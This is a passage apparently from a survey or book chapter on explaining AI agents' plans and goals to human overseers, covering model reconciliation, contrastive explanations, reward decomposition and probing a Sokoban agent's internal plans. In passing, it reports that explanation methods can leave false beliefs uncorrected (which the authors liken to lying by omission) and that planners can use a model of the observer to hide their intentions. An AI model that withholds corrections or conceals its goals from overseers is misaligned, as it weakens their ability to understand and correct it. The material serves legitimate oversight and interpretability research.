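- A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan look best. Here it is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm.
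- A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that will still hold up if the observer later learns any of the remaining differences. Here it contains two facts.

A plan patch explanation can include unnecessary facts and still fail to convince the observer that the robot's plan is best. Suppose the observer also wrongly believes that Fetch can throw the block to its destination. The robot's plan includes no throwing, so the explanation does not mention it. The observer hears three facts about moving and tucking and still prefers a plan in which Fetch picks up the block and throws it.

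The minimally complete explanation has a different weakness, which is that it can stop working when the observer learns another true fact. Suppose the observer accepts that moving requires a tucked arm, and later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. Because the observer still does not know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, the robot's plan, which made sense before, now seems to be missing a crouch.

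To prevent this, the minimally monotonic explanation includes the fact that tucking lowers the torso. The researchers pair this with the fact that moving requires a lowered torso, so their two-fact explanation does not contain their one-fact explanation. As the table shows, pairing the fact about tucking with the requirement for a tucked arm would work equally well. Length alone does not determine which pair to use, but in an earlier study the group found that people tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

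The shorter kind of explanation suits a single question from someone who will not see the robot again. Sreedharan and colleagues compare the choice to a doctor's, who tells patients less than other doctors but must not contradict what the patient heard earlier. An overseer who will watch the same agent for months is in the patient's position and has good reason to want the longer kind.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

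The program finds a minimally complete explanation with A*, the search algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in a noisy form to model an agent's planning. Here the search runs over models instead of situations:

1. Take the model with the fewest changes so far, beginning with the observer's unchanged model.
2. Run an optimal planner on this model, and compare the cost of the best plan with the cost of the robot's plan.
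3. If the costs are equal, stop. The changes made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that one entry, and return to the first step.

For Fetch, the unchanged model yields a three-step plan, so the program creates three models with one correction each. It tests all of these before any model with two corrections, which guarantees that the first explanation it finds is the shortest. To save time, it starts with corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the best plan for the current model. This ordering cut the search time by 29 to 66% in four Blocksworld problems but made little difference in most of the other problems.

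For a minimally monotonic explanation, the program works backwards from the robot's model to find how much it can safely leave out. In the Fetch example, the explanation must include the fact that tucking lowers the torso and at least one of the two requirements for moving.

Most of the computation goes into planning. The program has to solve a new planning problem optimally for every model it tests, and with k differences there are 2^k models. Sreedharan and colleagues measured the running time in Blocksworld, a standard block-stacking task, where they created the observer's model by deleting random preconditions and effects. The table shows how many seconds the program took to find a minimally complete explanation.

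| Blocksworld problem | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| Second | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
| Third | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
| Fourth | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

With ten differences, two of the four problems took nearly two hours. Ten is not many for a person with only a rough idea of how a robot works.

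The search shortens explanations more in some tasks than in others. In another set of Blocksworld problems with ten differences, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three facts, while the plan patch explanations contained between four and eight. In a delivery task with five differences, even the shortest explanation needed four or five facts, so the search saved at most one fact compared with listing every difference.

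A faster version replaces the optimal planner with three quick checks. First, the plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either the plan must score better there than in the observer's original model, or the plan the observer expected must no longer work. Third, every action in the plan must achieve something that a later step or the goal needs. This version usually found an explanation of the same size. In two of the delivery problems, though, it stopped at three facts when a complete explanation needed five, so another plan still looked better to the observer.

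Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, replace the A* search with a different method. They write both models as logical statements and look for the smallest set of the agent's statements that, added to the person's, implies the conclusion. Each failed attempt produces a group of statements from which every explanation must include at least one, and the next attempt uses the smallest selection that covers all the groups found so far. This was much faster than A* when the explanation was long or the models differed a great deal. But they also showed that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

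### Correcting the observer's idea of the goal

The goal is an entry in the task model, and the search treats it like any other entry. Suppose the observer now knows all about Fetch's arm and torso but thinks the block has to go to the shelf, when it has to go to the table. The robot picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves to the table and puts the block down. In the observer's model, this plan does not reach the goal.

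The program must make two changes to correct this. If it only deletes "the block is on the shelf" from the observer's version of the goal, nothing remains to achieve, and the best plan is to do nothing. If it only adds "the block is on the table", the goal requires the block to be in two places at once. With both changes, the robot's plan is the best one, and the explanation is that the robot's goal is to get the block to the table, not to the shelf.

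However, the program corrects the observer's mistake about the goal only if that mistake makes the plan look bad. The robot on the three-by-three grid goes up, up, right, right to the corner where the parcel lies. If its goal is to reach the corner but the observer thinks it is fetching the parcel, the plan looks perfectly good under either goal. The minimally complete explanation is then empty, and the observer remains wrong about the goal. A model patch explanation would have revealed the actual goal. An overseer who cares about the goal should therefore have the program report it every time, whether or not the plan needs explaining.

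The definition allows goals to be corrected in this way, but the main experiments did not test it. The timing experiments used missing preconditions and effects, and the group's user studies used differences in a map. Most participants in the user studies could judge plans correctly with the help of these explanations. The researchers say their algorithms treat all changes alike, which is true of the search, but people may not take in a correction about a goal as easily as one about a corridor on a map.

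Observers can also be wrong about what the agent prefers. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that preferences and the criteria for a good plan could count as part of the model. If an observer thinks a robot is minimising time when it is minimising battery use, the explanation would then need to correct that part of the observer's model.

### When the observer's model is uncertain

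So far the program has had an exact model of the observer's beliefs. Suppose instead that the model leaves open whether the observer knows that moving requires a lowered torso. The tucked-arm fact is a complete explanation if the observer doesn't know this, but otherwise it leaves the plan looking unworkable, as in the fifth row of the table.

Sreedharan and colleagues mark such entries as possible and give each a probability. They then offer three ways to proceed:

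- A conformant explanation works for every observer the program considers possible. Here it could state that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso.
- A conditional explanation begins with a question. If the observer has not heard about the torso requirement, the program mentions the tucked arm. If the observer has, the program says that tucking lowers the torso. Either way, one question and one fact are enough.
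- An anytime explanation starts from guesses about the observer. The program finds an explanation that fits them, asks whether the guesses are right, and resumes the search if they are not.

With k uncertain entries, the observer may have any of 2^k models. To avoid planning in all of them, the program builds two extreme models. In the easiest, actions have none of the uncertain requirements and all of the uncertain benefits. In the hardest, they have all of the uncertain requirements and none of the uncertain benefits. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. If it is also optimal in the easiest model, it is optimal in all of them, because any plan that works in one of them also works in the easiest. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for a separate search in each. With two possible models, it saved no time.

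In 30 test problems from three tasks, the anytime method always gave its first answer within 30 seconds, while the search for a conformant explanation took up to 29 minutes. But the anytime method usually led to a longer exchange, with more questions and facts combined than there were facts in the conformant explanation.

Asking questions first also raises a problem for oversight. If the observer's answer shows that the plan already looks best, the program stops, even if some of the observer's other beliefs are false. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people could regard this as lying by omission.

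### Acting as the observer expects

An agent can also choose a plan that the observer will find natural, instead of correcting the observer's model. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) calls a plan explicable if the robot can carry it out and its cost in the observer's model is close to the lowest that model allows. Fetch cannot do this because the observer expects it to move without tucking its arm, which is unsafe.

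*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot with more choice. It has to cross a damaged building while a commander follows its progress from outside. The commander wrongly believes that a passage near the destination is open and that a passage on the robot's best route is blocked. The robot could also take a third route, but it would first have to clear rubble, which takes a lot of effort.

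| What the robot does | What it tells the commander | How the plan looks to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the rubble | Nothing | Acceptable, but not the best |
| Clears the rubble | The passage near the destination is blocked | The best available |
| Takes its own best route | The passage near the destination is blocked, and the one on its route is open | The best available |

Chakraborti and colleagues turn this choice into a calculation. Among the plans that are optimal in the corrected model, the robot picks the one that minimises

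|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R))

where |E| is the number of corrections and α is the weight on the robot's extra effort. Suppose clearing the rubble costs 10 more than the best route. Clearing it and making one correction then scores 1 + 10α, while taking the best route and making two corrections scores 2. The robot should clear the rubble only if α is below 0.1, for instance because the commander is too busy to listen.

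An agent can reveal its goal without words by following a legible plan, one that leaves the observer in less doubt about which of several goals it has. On the grid used earlier for goal recognition, an agent that wants C, the diagonally opposite corner, can reach it in eight steps whether it begins with two steps right or with one step right and one up. By Ramírez and Geffner's cost formula with β at 1, C has a probability of 0.36 after two steps right, lower than A's, and 0.68 after one step right and one up. The second opening is more legible and makes the route no longer, though in many tasks an agent has to take a longer route to make its goal clear.

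Legible behaviour gives the overseer information about the goal if the agent chooses its route in order to be understood. Explicable behaviour leaves the overseer's mistakes uncorrected and removes the surprise that might have exposed them. The CoinRun agent did what its designers expected during training, and they learned nothing about its goal. Chakraborti and colleagues note that planners can also use a model of the observer to hide their intentions.

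### Where the observer's model comes from

One objection to this approach is that nobody can write down what another person believes about a robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* concedes much of this. It assumes that the observer's model is available, in the same formal language as the robot's, and says that in practice a program would have to learn it.

The assumption is reasonable in some workplaces. The later empirical study *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* points out that search-and-rescue teams start from a shared blueprint, so the robot can track what it has seen that the commander has not. Sreedharan and colleagues say that people in factories and households often have settled expectations about how to do a task, and an engineer can write these down.

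For other settings, their book describes two ways to explain a plan with less knowledge of the observer's beliefs. One is to learn people's reactions instead. Researchers show people the steps of various plans and facts about the robot, and ask whether each step makes sense. A program learns to predict the answers, then looks for the set of facts that is easiest to convey and after which every step should make sense. This method is only as good as its predictions, and it assumes that the eventual observer resembles the people who answered.

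The other approach is to assume that the observer knows a simplified version of the robot's model, or nothing at all, and to wait for a question. If someone asks why Fetch doesn't just pick up the block and move, the program looks for the fewest details that rule out the suggestion and replies that moving requires a tucked arm. The program doesn't need a record of the person's other beliefs. If the person has a false belief rather than just missing a fact, the program can still rule out the suggestion, but the person may have to ask more questions about the robot's own plan.

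Recent systems use language models to work out how a person's model of the task differs from the robot's, based on what the person says. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can correct either the person's model or the robot's. The dialogue begins when the person interrupts or does something that conflicts with the robot's expectations.

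Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair with a robot arm. They consider it unrealistic to expect users to describe all their beliefs. When a user asks why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to a green mug among the objects the robot can recognise. It then checks whether the robot has located one in the room, and whether anything prevents the grasp. The system gives the first failed check as the explanation. The user can also correct the robot's records. If the robot will not open a drawer because it is recorded as already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the program changes the record.

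This answers the objection for a narrow kind of question. Besch and colleagues' system explains why the robot cannot do something. Its categories of misunderstanding cover objects and actions but not the robot's goal, presumably because the user sets the goal. The language model also has to infer what the user meant, so the system cannot offer the guarantee that comes with a fully written model.

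Even with a perfect record of the observer's beliefs, the basic method can fail because it assumes that the observer can plan as well as the program. Someone may know every fact about a task and still be unable to tell whether a 200-step plan is the best one. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the test so that a plan counts as explained once its cost is within a set margin of the lowest. That allows for an observer who plans slightly worse than the program, but not for one who cannot follow the plan at all. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds that both the original method and the conformant version consider only optimal plans, which many planners do not produce.

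The method needs both the observer's model and the agent's model, M_R, including the agent's goal. When the agent is a trained network, nobody has written down M_R. The observer's model is easier to obtain, because the overseer can at least answer questions about it.

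## Answering why the agent did not take another course

People who question an agent's plan often have a particular alternative in mind, called the foil. Answering "why this and not that?" requires less knowledge of the questioner than model reconciliation does, because the questioner supplies the foil. A planner can use its task model to compute what the foil would lead to. A trained network has no written task model, but many networks estimate the future reward of each available action, and researchers have tried to answer the question from those estimates.

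### Why-questions and their foils

Tim Miller, who surveyed social science research on explanation, argued that why-questions are typically contrastive, even when the questioner doesn't state the alternative, or foil. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Benjamin Krarup and colleagues illustrate the danger of guessing the wrong foil with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

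A foil can be a set of plans rather than one complete plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the foil in "why is this action not in the plan?" is the set of all plans that contain the action, and the foil in "why this plan?" is the set of all other plans.

Krarup and colleagues tested how common such questions are by showing 15 people plans for three tasks and collecting the 168 questions they asked. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. In the most common form, 75 questions asked why the plan included a certain action at all. Another 35 asked why the agent took one action at a certain point instead of another.

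The participants already knew the task model, including the goal, so they had no reason to ask what the plan was for. People who know less may ask different questions. In a project to automate drilling, users at first asked mainly about the model as a whole, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it. An overseer of a trained network is more like those users at the start of the project than like the participants.

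### Replanning with the user's suggestion

Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by making the planner follow the user's suggestion:

1. The user picks one of the seven forms and fills in the actions or times.
2. A program turns the question into a constraint φ, such as "the plan must include action A".
3. The program adds φ to the task model Π. Any plan for the restricted model, written Π × φ, is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ.
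4. The same planner solves the restricted model.
5. The program checks the new plan against the original model, then displays the two plans side by side with their costs and differences.

The user can then question the new plan, and this question adds a second constraint to the first. The method is a limited form of model reconciliation.

In the main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can store a pallet there, and it cannot prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. Plans that take less time are better. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both pallets, although early in the plan Tom is at shelf 6, next to the second pallet. The user asks why Tom does not pick up that pallet.

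| | Original plan | Plan with the user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Prepares both shelves, then moves out of the way | Prepares both shelves, goes back to shelf 6 and delivers the second pallet |
| Jerry | Delivers both pallets | Waits until Tom has left shelf 6, then delivers the first pallet |
| Cost | 20.003 | 23.502 |

The suggestion makes the plan about 3.5 minutes longer because Tom has to prepare shelf 1 before picking up the pallet, which means an extra trip back to shelf 6, and Jerry cannot enter shelf 6 while Tom occupies it. The user has to work this out from the two lists of actions. In a later trial, users rated the comparisons as fairly satisfying, but some still wanted the program to give the reasoning behind an action.

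The program forces an action into the plan by inventing a fact that only this action makes true and adding that fact to the goal. The planner can satisfy this constraint without making any use of the action. Fox and colleagues had warned that a planner might carry out the user's action, undo it and return to its original plan. Something similar happens when the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, which neither delivery needs. The new plan includes the action but does not use its result, and the plan's cost is 23.004. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to a delivery. The cost rose to 29.003 because Tom now puts the first pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again on the way to shelf 6.

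The comparison also depends on how plans are measured. Fox and colleagues note that one plan may take longer but be cheaper than another, so a planner has to infer whether the questioner cares more about time or money. If it infers wrongly, it can give an answer that is correct but doesn't address what the questioner meant.

Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about 12 planning problems to test the method in practice. For each problem, the median extra planning time was under four seconds. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 questions. Of these, 30 required it to leave out an action, which was the request people in the first study had made most often. Such failures are hard to interpret because the action may be essential or the planner may just need more time.

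The foil was sometimes better than the original plan. In one problem about moving crates, adding a randomly chosen constraint led the planner to a plan about a third shorter than its first. Contrastive questions can therefore help people find poor plans as well as justify good ones.

### Which goals rule each other out

A single alternative plan can mislead the user because it may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, instead look for what all plans that follow the user's suggestion have in common. They study tasks where the agent cannot achieve every goal, and answer "why don't you achieve this?" by listing what the agent would have to give up.

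In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a truck has three packages to deliver to different places and 13 units of fuel, enough to deliver any two but not all three. Suppose its plan leaves out the first package, and the user asks why. Replanning might produce a plan that delivers the first and second packages. The user could then wrongly conclude that the first and third conflict. Their answer is instead that delivering the first package means giving up either the second or the third. With 16 units of fuel, this conflict disappears.

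In general, the answer is that every plan achieving all the goals in a set A fails to achieve at least one goal in a set B. To find these conflicts, the program first has a planner check whether any plan achieves the full set of goals. If none does, the program tries every set with one goal fewer, and so on. It reports each set that no plan can achieve but that becomes achievable if any one goal is dropped. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of goals. A specific question reduces the work, because the program can treat the goal being asked about as compulsory and look for conflicts only among the rest.

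*RADAR-X* (2020) applies a similar idea to the foil itself. If no plan can include all the actions the user suggests, the program finds the largest groups of those actions that can each fit into one plan and lets the user choose a group.

Both methods depend on users asking good questions, which people outside the field find difficult. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn everyday questions into formal ones, while conventional algorithms still compute the conflicts. In one task, a parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner learns that this would mean cancelling the children's sports match. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range, so the researchers added a component that suggests questions.

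### Simulating what the foil would lead to

A trained agent has no task model to replan with, and its Q-function, if it has one, only estimates the future reward for each action. "Going right has a value of 3 and going left has a value of −1" is no more helpful than "because it got me closer to the goal". An explanation can instead show which situations each action would lead to, or which kinds of reward it would bring. Saulières counts 16 works that explain a choice through expected states and 10 through expected rewards.

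van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, take the first approach. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program turns this foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the learned values:

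Q_foil(s,a) = Q_learned(s,a) + Q_question(s,a)

The bonus makes the suggested actions more attractive than the learned ones near the agent's current state. It shrinks with distance d in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), so about 37% remains at σ and almost none at 3σ. The agent can still depart from the suggestion if another action has a high enough learned value, unlike a planner under a constraint.

The program then simulates both policies for a set number of steps and lists the consequences that only one of them has. The answer might be that the foil would take the agent next to the monster, whereas the learned route only passes through the forest.

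This method requires a model that predicts the effects of actions, which a second network can learn if nobody has written one. It also requires labels such as "next to the monster", which people choose in advance, although some later methods learn them. When actions have uncertain effects, the simplest version follows only the most probable outcome at each step. If an agent avoids a trap because of a small chance of slipping, the explanation would leave out that reason.

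In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information, but the survey did not test whether these explanations helped them understand the agent better. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared explanations of a whole policy with explanations of only how it differs from a policy the reader already knows. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive explanation leaves out what the two policies share, but the reader has to keep the other policy in mind, so it is not necessarily easier to follow.

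### Splitting the reward into parts

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues took the second approach in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Many reward functions are sums of several kinds of reward, such as points for a coin and penalties for danger, but the agent normally receives only the total. If it receives each kind separately, it can learn a Q-function for each, and these add up to the usual Q-function. Comparing two actions' Q-values for each kind of reward then shows the advantages and disadvantages of each action.

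Suppose an agent goes right, and the overseer asks why it did not go left.

| Type of reward | Going right | Going left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Danger | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Time | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +3 | −1 | +4 |

With a dozen types of reward, the full list of differences would be hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts:

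- The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the disadvantages of going right add up to 2. The coin's advantage is 6, so the coin alone is a sufficient reason.
- The negative part shows why every advantage in the positive part is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs those advantages once the smallest of them is removed. Without the coin nothing remains, so a single disadvantage is enough. Danger and time tie at 1, and the program picks one by a fixed rule.

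If the coin's advantage were only 1.5 but going right also led to a gem worth 1, neither the coin nor the gem alone would outweigh the disadvantages, so the positive part would contain both. Without the gem, an advantage of 1.5 would remain, and the negative part would need both danger and time to outweigh it.

The estimates must all refer to the same future behaviour. An earlier method trained the estimate for each reward as if the agent's later actions would pursue that reward alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept pushing against a wall until time ran out. By its own estimates, any action except taking the treasure would lead to both gold and treasure, but it never went to fetch the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every estimate on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total.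 They proved that the estimates then converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They also applied the method to neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

The most relevant result for an overseer comes from Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The agent gets 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for behavior such as slowing down and getting closer to the landing pad. The agents trained with consistent estimates landed safely, but their explanations showed that the shaping rewards governed almost all their choices. Even near the pad, the reward for landing and the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. The successful landings alone would not have revealed this, and an agent that follows shaping rewards may behave badly where they no longer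 lead to a safe landing.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, a large family in which the value estimate helps train a separate policy. In such an agent, the parts explain the value estimate but not necessarily the policy's choices, which did not match the value estimate in the CoinRun agent.

### Whether values reveal the intended outcome

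*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that a trained value function does not contain enough information to recover the outcome an agent expects. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between up and down twice. The first choice brings no reward. The second brings 2 if it matches the first and 1 if it does not. The agent can collect 2 by going up twice or down twice, and the value at the start is 2 in both cases. An observer who sees only this number cannot tell which route the agent expects to take.

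The same problem arises with the robot on the three-by-three grid. The value at its starting square is 6 whether it plans to go up twice and then right twice, or right twice and then up twice.

Yau and colleagues conclude that when an environment has several optimal policies, no method can recover the intended outcome after training. Their proof supports a narrower conclusion, because it relies on a tie between two first moves and on an observer who sees a single value. In their example, an observer with the full table of values and a model of where each action leads could start with either first move, follow the highest values from there, and see exactly what the agent would do next.

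However, such a simulation shows what the agent would do now, which may differ from what it learned to expect in training. For example, a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of past hands stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Simulating further draws from the real deck would show the true odds, not the mistaken estimate that led the agent to stop.

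Their remedy is to record the expected future during training. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps a "belief map" H(s,a), which estimates how often it will later visit every state and take every action there. It updates the map together with the Q-function:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a*) − Q(s,a)]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest value there, α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future steps. 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The two rules are identical except that the second adds a visit where the first adds a reward. If the Q-values and the learned map both start at zero, multiplying each entry in the learned map by its reward and adding the results always gives the Q-value.

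On the grid with γ at 1, the map for up, up, right, right has a 1 for each of its four moves. Their rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +9, which add up to 6. The map for right, right, up, up has its 1s in four other places and gives the same total, so the two routes have different maps but the same value.

Subtracting one map from the other explains why the agent chose one action over another. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the difference revealed two routes that the agent valued equally. In another state, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place.

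The exact match between map and value holds only for agents that store their values in a table. For a deep network, a second network has to learn the map, and the learned map can be wrong. Yau and colleagues warn that an incorrect account of an agent's intention could lead people to make harmful corrections. Mapping every state is also practical only in small environments.

Later methods record less. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* shows how to retrain existing Atari agents to estimate when each future reward will arrive, with little loss of performance. An overseer who can retrain an agent therefore doesn't need to have planned for explanations from the start, although the estimates cover rewards, not the states that produce them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam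 (2025) also recover the timing that a single value leaves out. They explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

### What a foil reveals about the goal

In the planning methods, a foil shows what reaching the goal another way would require. Every alternative plan has to reach the same goal, so the goal itself is not in question. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user knows and shares this goal.

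A contrast can still provide evidence about an unknown goal if the answer depends on which candidate goal the robot has. On the three-by-three grid, the route through the puddle is worse than the robot's own route whether the robot wants the parcel or the corner, so this foil does not help distinguish the two goals. If the parcel is instead in the top-left square and the robot still goes up, up, right, right, the overseer can ask why it did not stop after two moves. If its goal were the parcel, stopping there would have taken two moves instead of four, so either the robot plans badly or it has another goal. If its goal is the corner, stopping early would not have reached it. Ramírez and Geffner's method of goal recognition makes much the same comparison for every candidate goal.

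Reward decomposition relies on the designer to choose and name the parts of the reward, so its explanations can mislead. In CoinRun, the only reward is for the coin. If an agent using reward decomposition learned to expect this reward at the right-hand end, the explanation for going right would be "coin", even in a level where the coin was somewhere else. The label would correctly identify the reward the agent had learned to predict, but it would mislead an overseer about what the agent was heading for. A belief map from the original training levels would not show whether the agent was heading for the coin or the right-hand end, because it would include both.

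*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a foil to identify which outcomes an agent intended. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. A robot surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would be no better if it also guaranteed death. In the earlier table, adding the coin's 6 points to going left would raise its total from −1 to 5, more than the 3 for going right, so the coin was intended. Adding the danger to going left would make it worse, so the danger was not intended.

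This calculation depends on the accuracy of the estimates in the table. An overseer who doubts them can change the environment instead, for example by putting the coin on the left and watching which way the agent goes. Koch and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved the coin. The definition also counts useful means as intended, so an agent that collects keys to open chests intends both to get the keys and to open the chests. To tell whether it collects keys only to open chests, the overseer has to watch what it does once it has more keys than it can use.

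## Finding plans inside game-playing networks

The mechanistic view comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Its standard is stricter than that of the methods so far, because an explanation must describe the computation that produced the behaviour.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Suppose a network moves the robot on the three-by-three grid up, up, right, right. "It planned the best route to the parcel" fits this behaviour. But if the network has only memorised one move for each square, the explanation is wrong about how it chose those moves. The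 overseer would notice the error when the puddle moved, because the network, unlike a planner, would not change its route.

### A Sokoban agent without a world model

Much of the evidence that a network can contain a plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The agent cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

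*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a DRC agent, a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps and has no world model (a component built to predict what its actions will lead to). Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. Before each move, the network updates these numbers in three rounds, which the researchers call ticks, combining each square's numbers with those of its neighbours.

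Earlier work showed that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, as if they used the time to think. Bush and colleagues did not take this as proof of planning, because another mechanism could produce the same behaviour. They count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

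### Reading the plan with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, while the network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score:

score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is the list of numbers at the place being probed, and w_k is the probe's list of weights for answer k. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe returns the answer with the highest score. For example, if a square had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the weights were (1, 0) for "up" and (−1, 1) for "never", the scores would be 2 and −1, and the probe would return "up".

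Bush and colleagues trained probes to answer two questions about every square:

- Will the agent step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction next time?
- Will the agent push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction next time?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct answers for training by letting the agent finish each level and then looking back at what it had done. A probe has only 160 weights (32 numbers per square times five answers), far too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself.

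The probes did much better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity. Adding the activity from neighbouring squares hardly helped, which means the network keeps its information about each square at the position matching that square. The probes' answers for all the squares form a map of arrows. Most of the arrows join into paths from boxes to targets, and they often show a complete solution early in the level.

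The maps also contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path. Mistakes were more common in the agent's own route than in the boxes' routes, and they nearly always disappeared as the level went on. An overseer who reads the map at a single moment may therefore see a plan the agent is about to drop.

### How the decoded plan develops

The arrows change from tick to tick. In a process called bidirectional search, paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have left the agent blocking the corridor, unable to get behind the box or to reach another box beyond. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, the only one the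 upper box could reach. The arrows for the lower box then switched to a different target.

Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. This evidence is the weakest part of their case, because it depends on inspecting examples and they designed many of the levels to make the plans easy to see. They measured the effect of thinking time more systematically by making the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. They also compared snapshots of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only when the probes could read its plans well.

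### Changing the plan

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information that the probe reads. To find out whether the DRC agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the network's activity at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for answer k there. If the agent acts on the same information, its behaviour should change accordingly.

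The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the "never" weights on squares along the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

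| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one vector to the next. Any disturbance on the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it. The probe vectors still worked much better in every case except box paths in the first layer. After the edits, the probes also showed arrows along the rest of the long route, which had not been edited. This suggests that the network had formed a new plan instead of just responding to the edit at one square.

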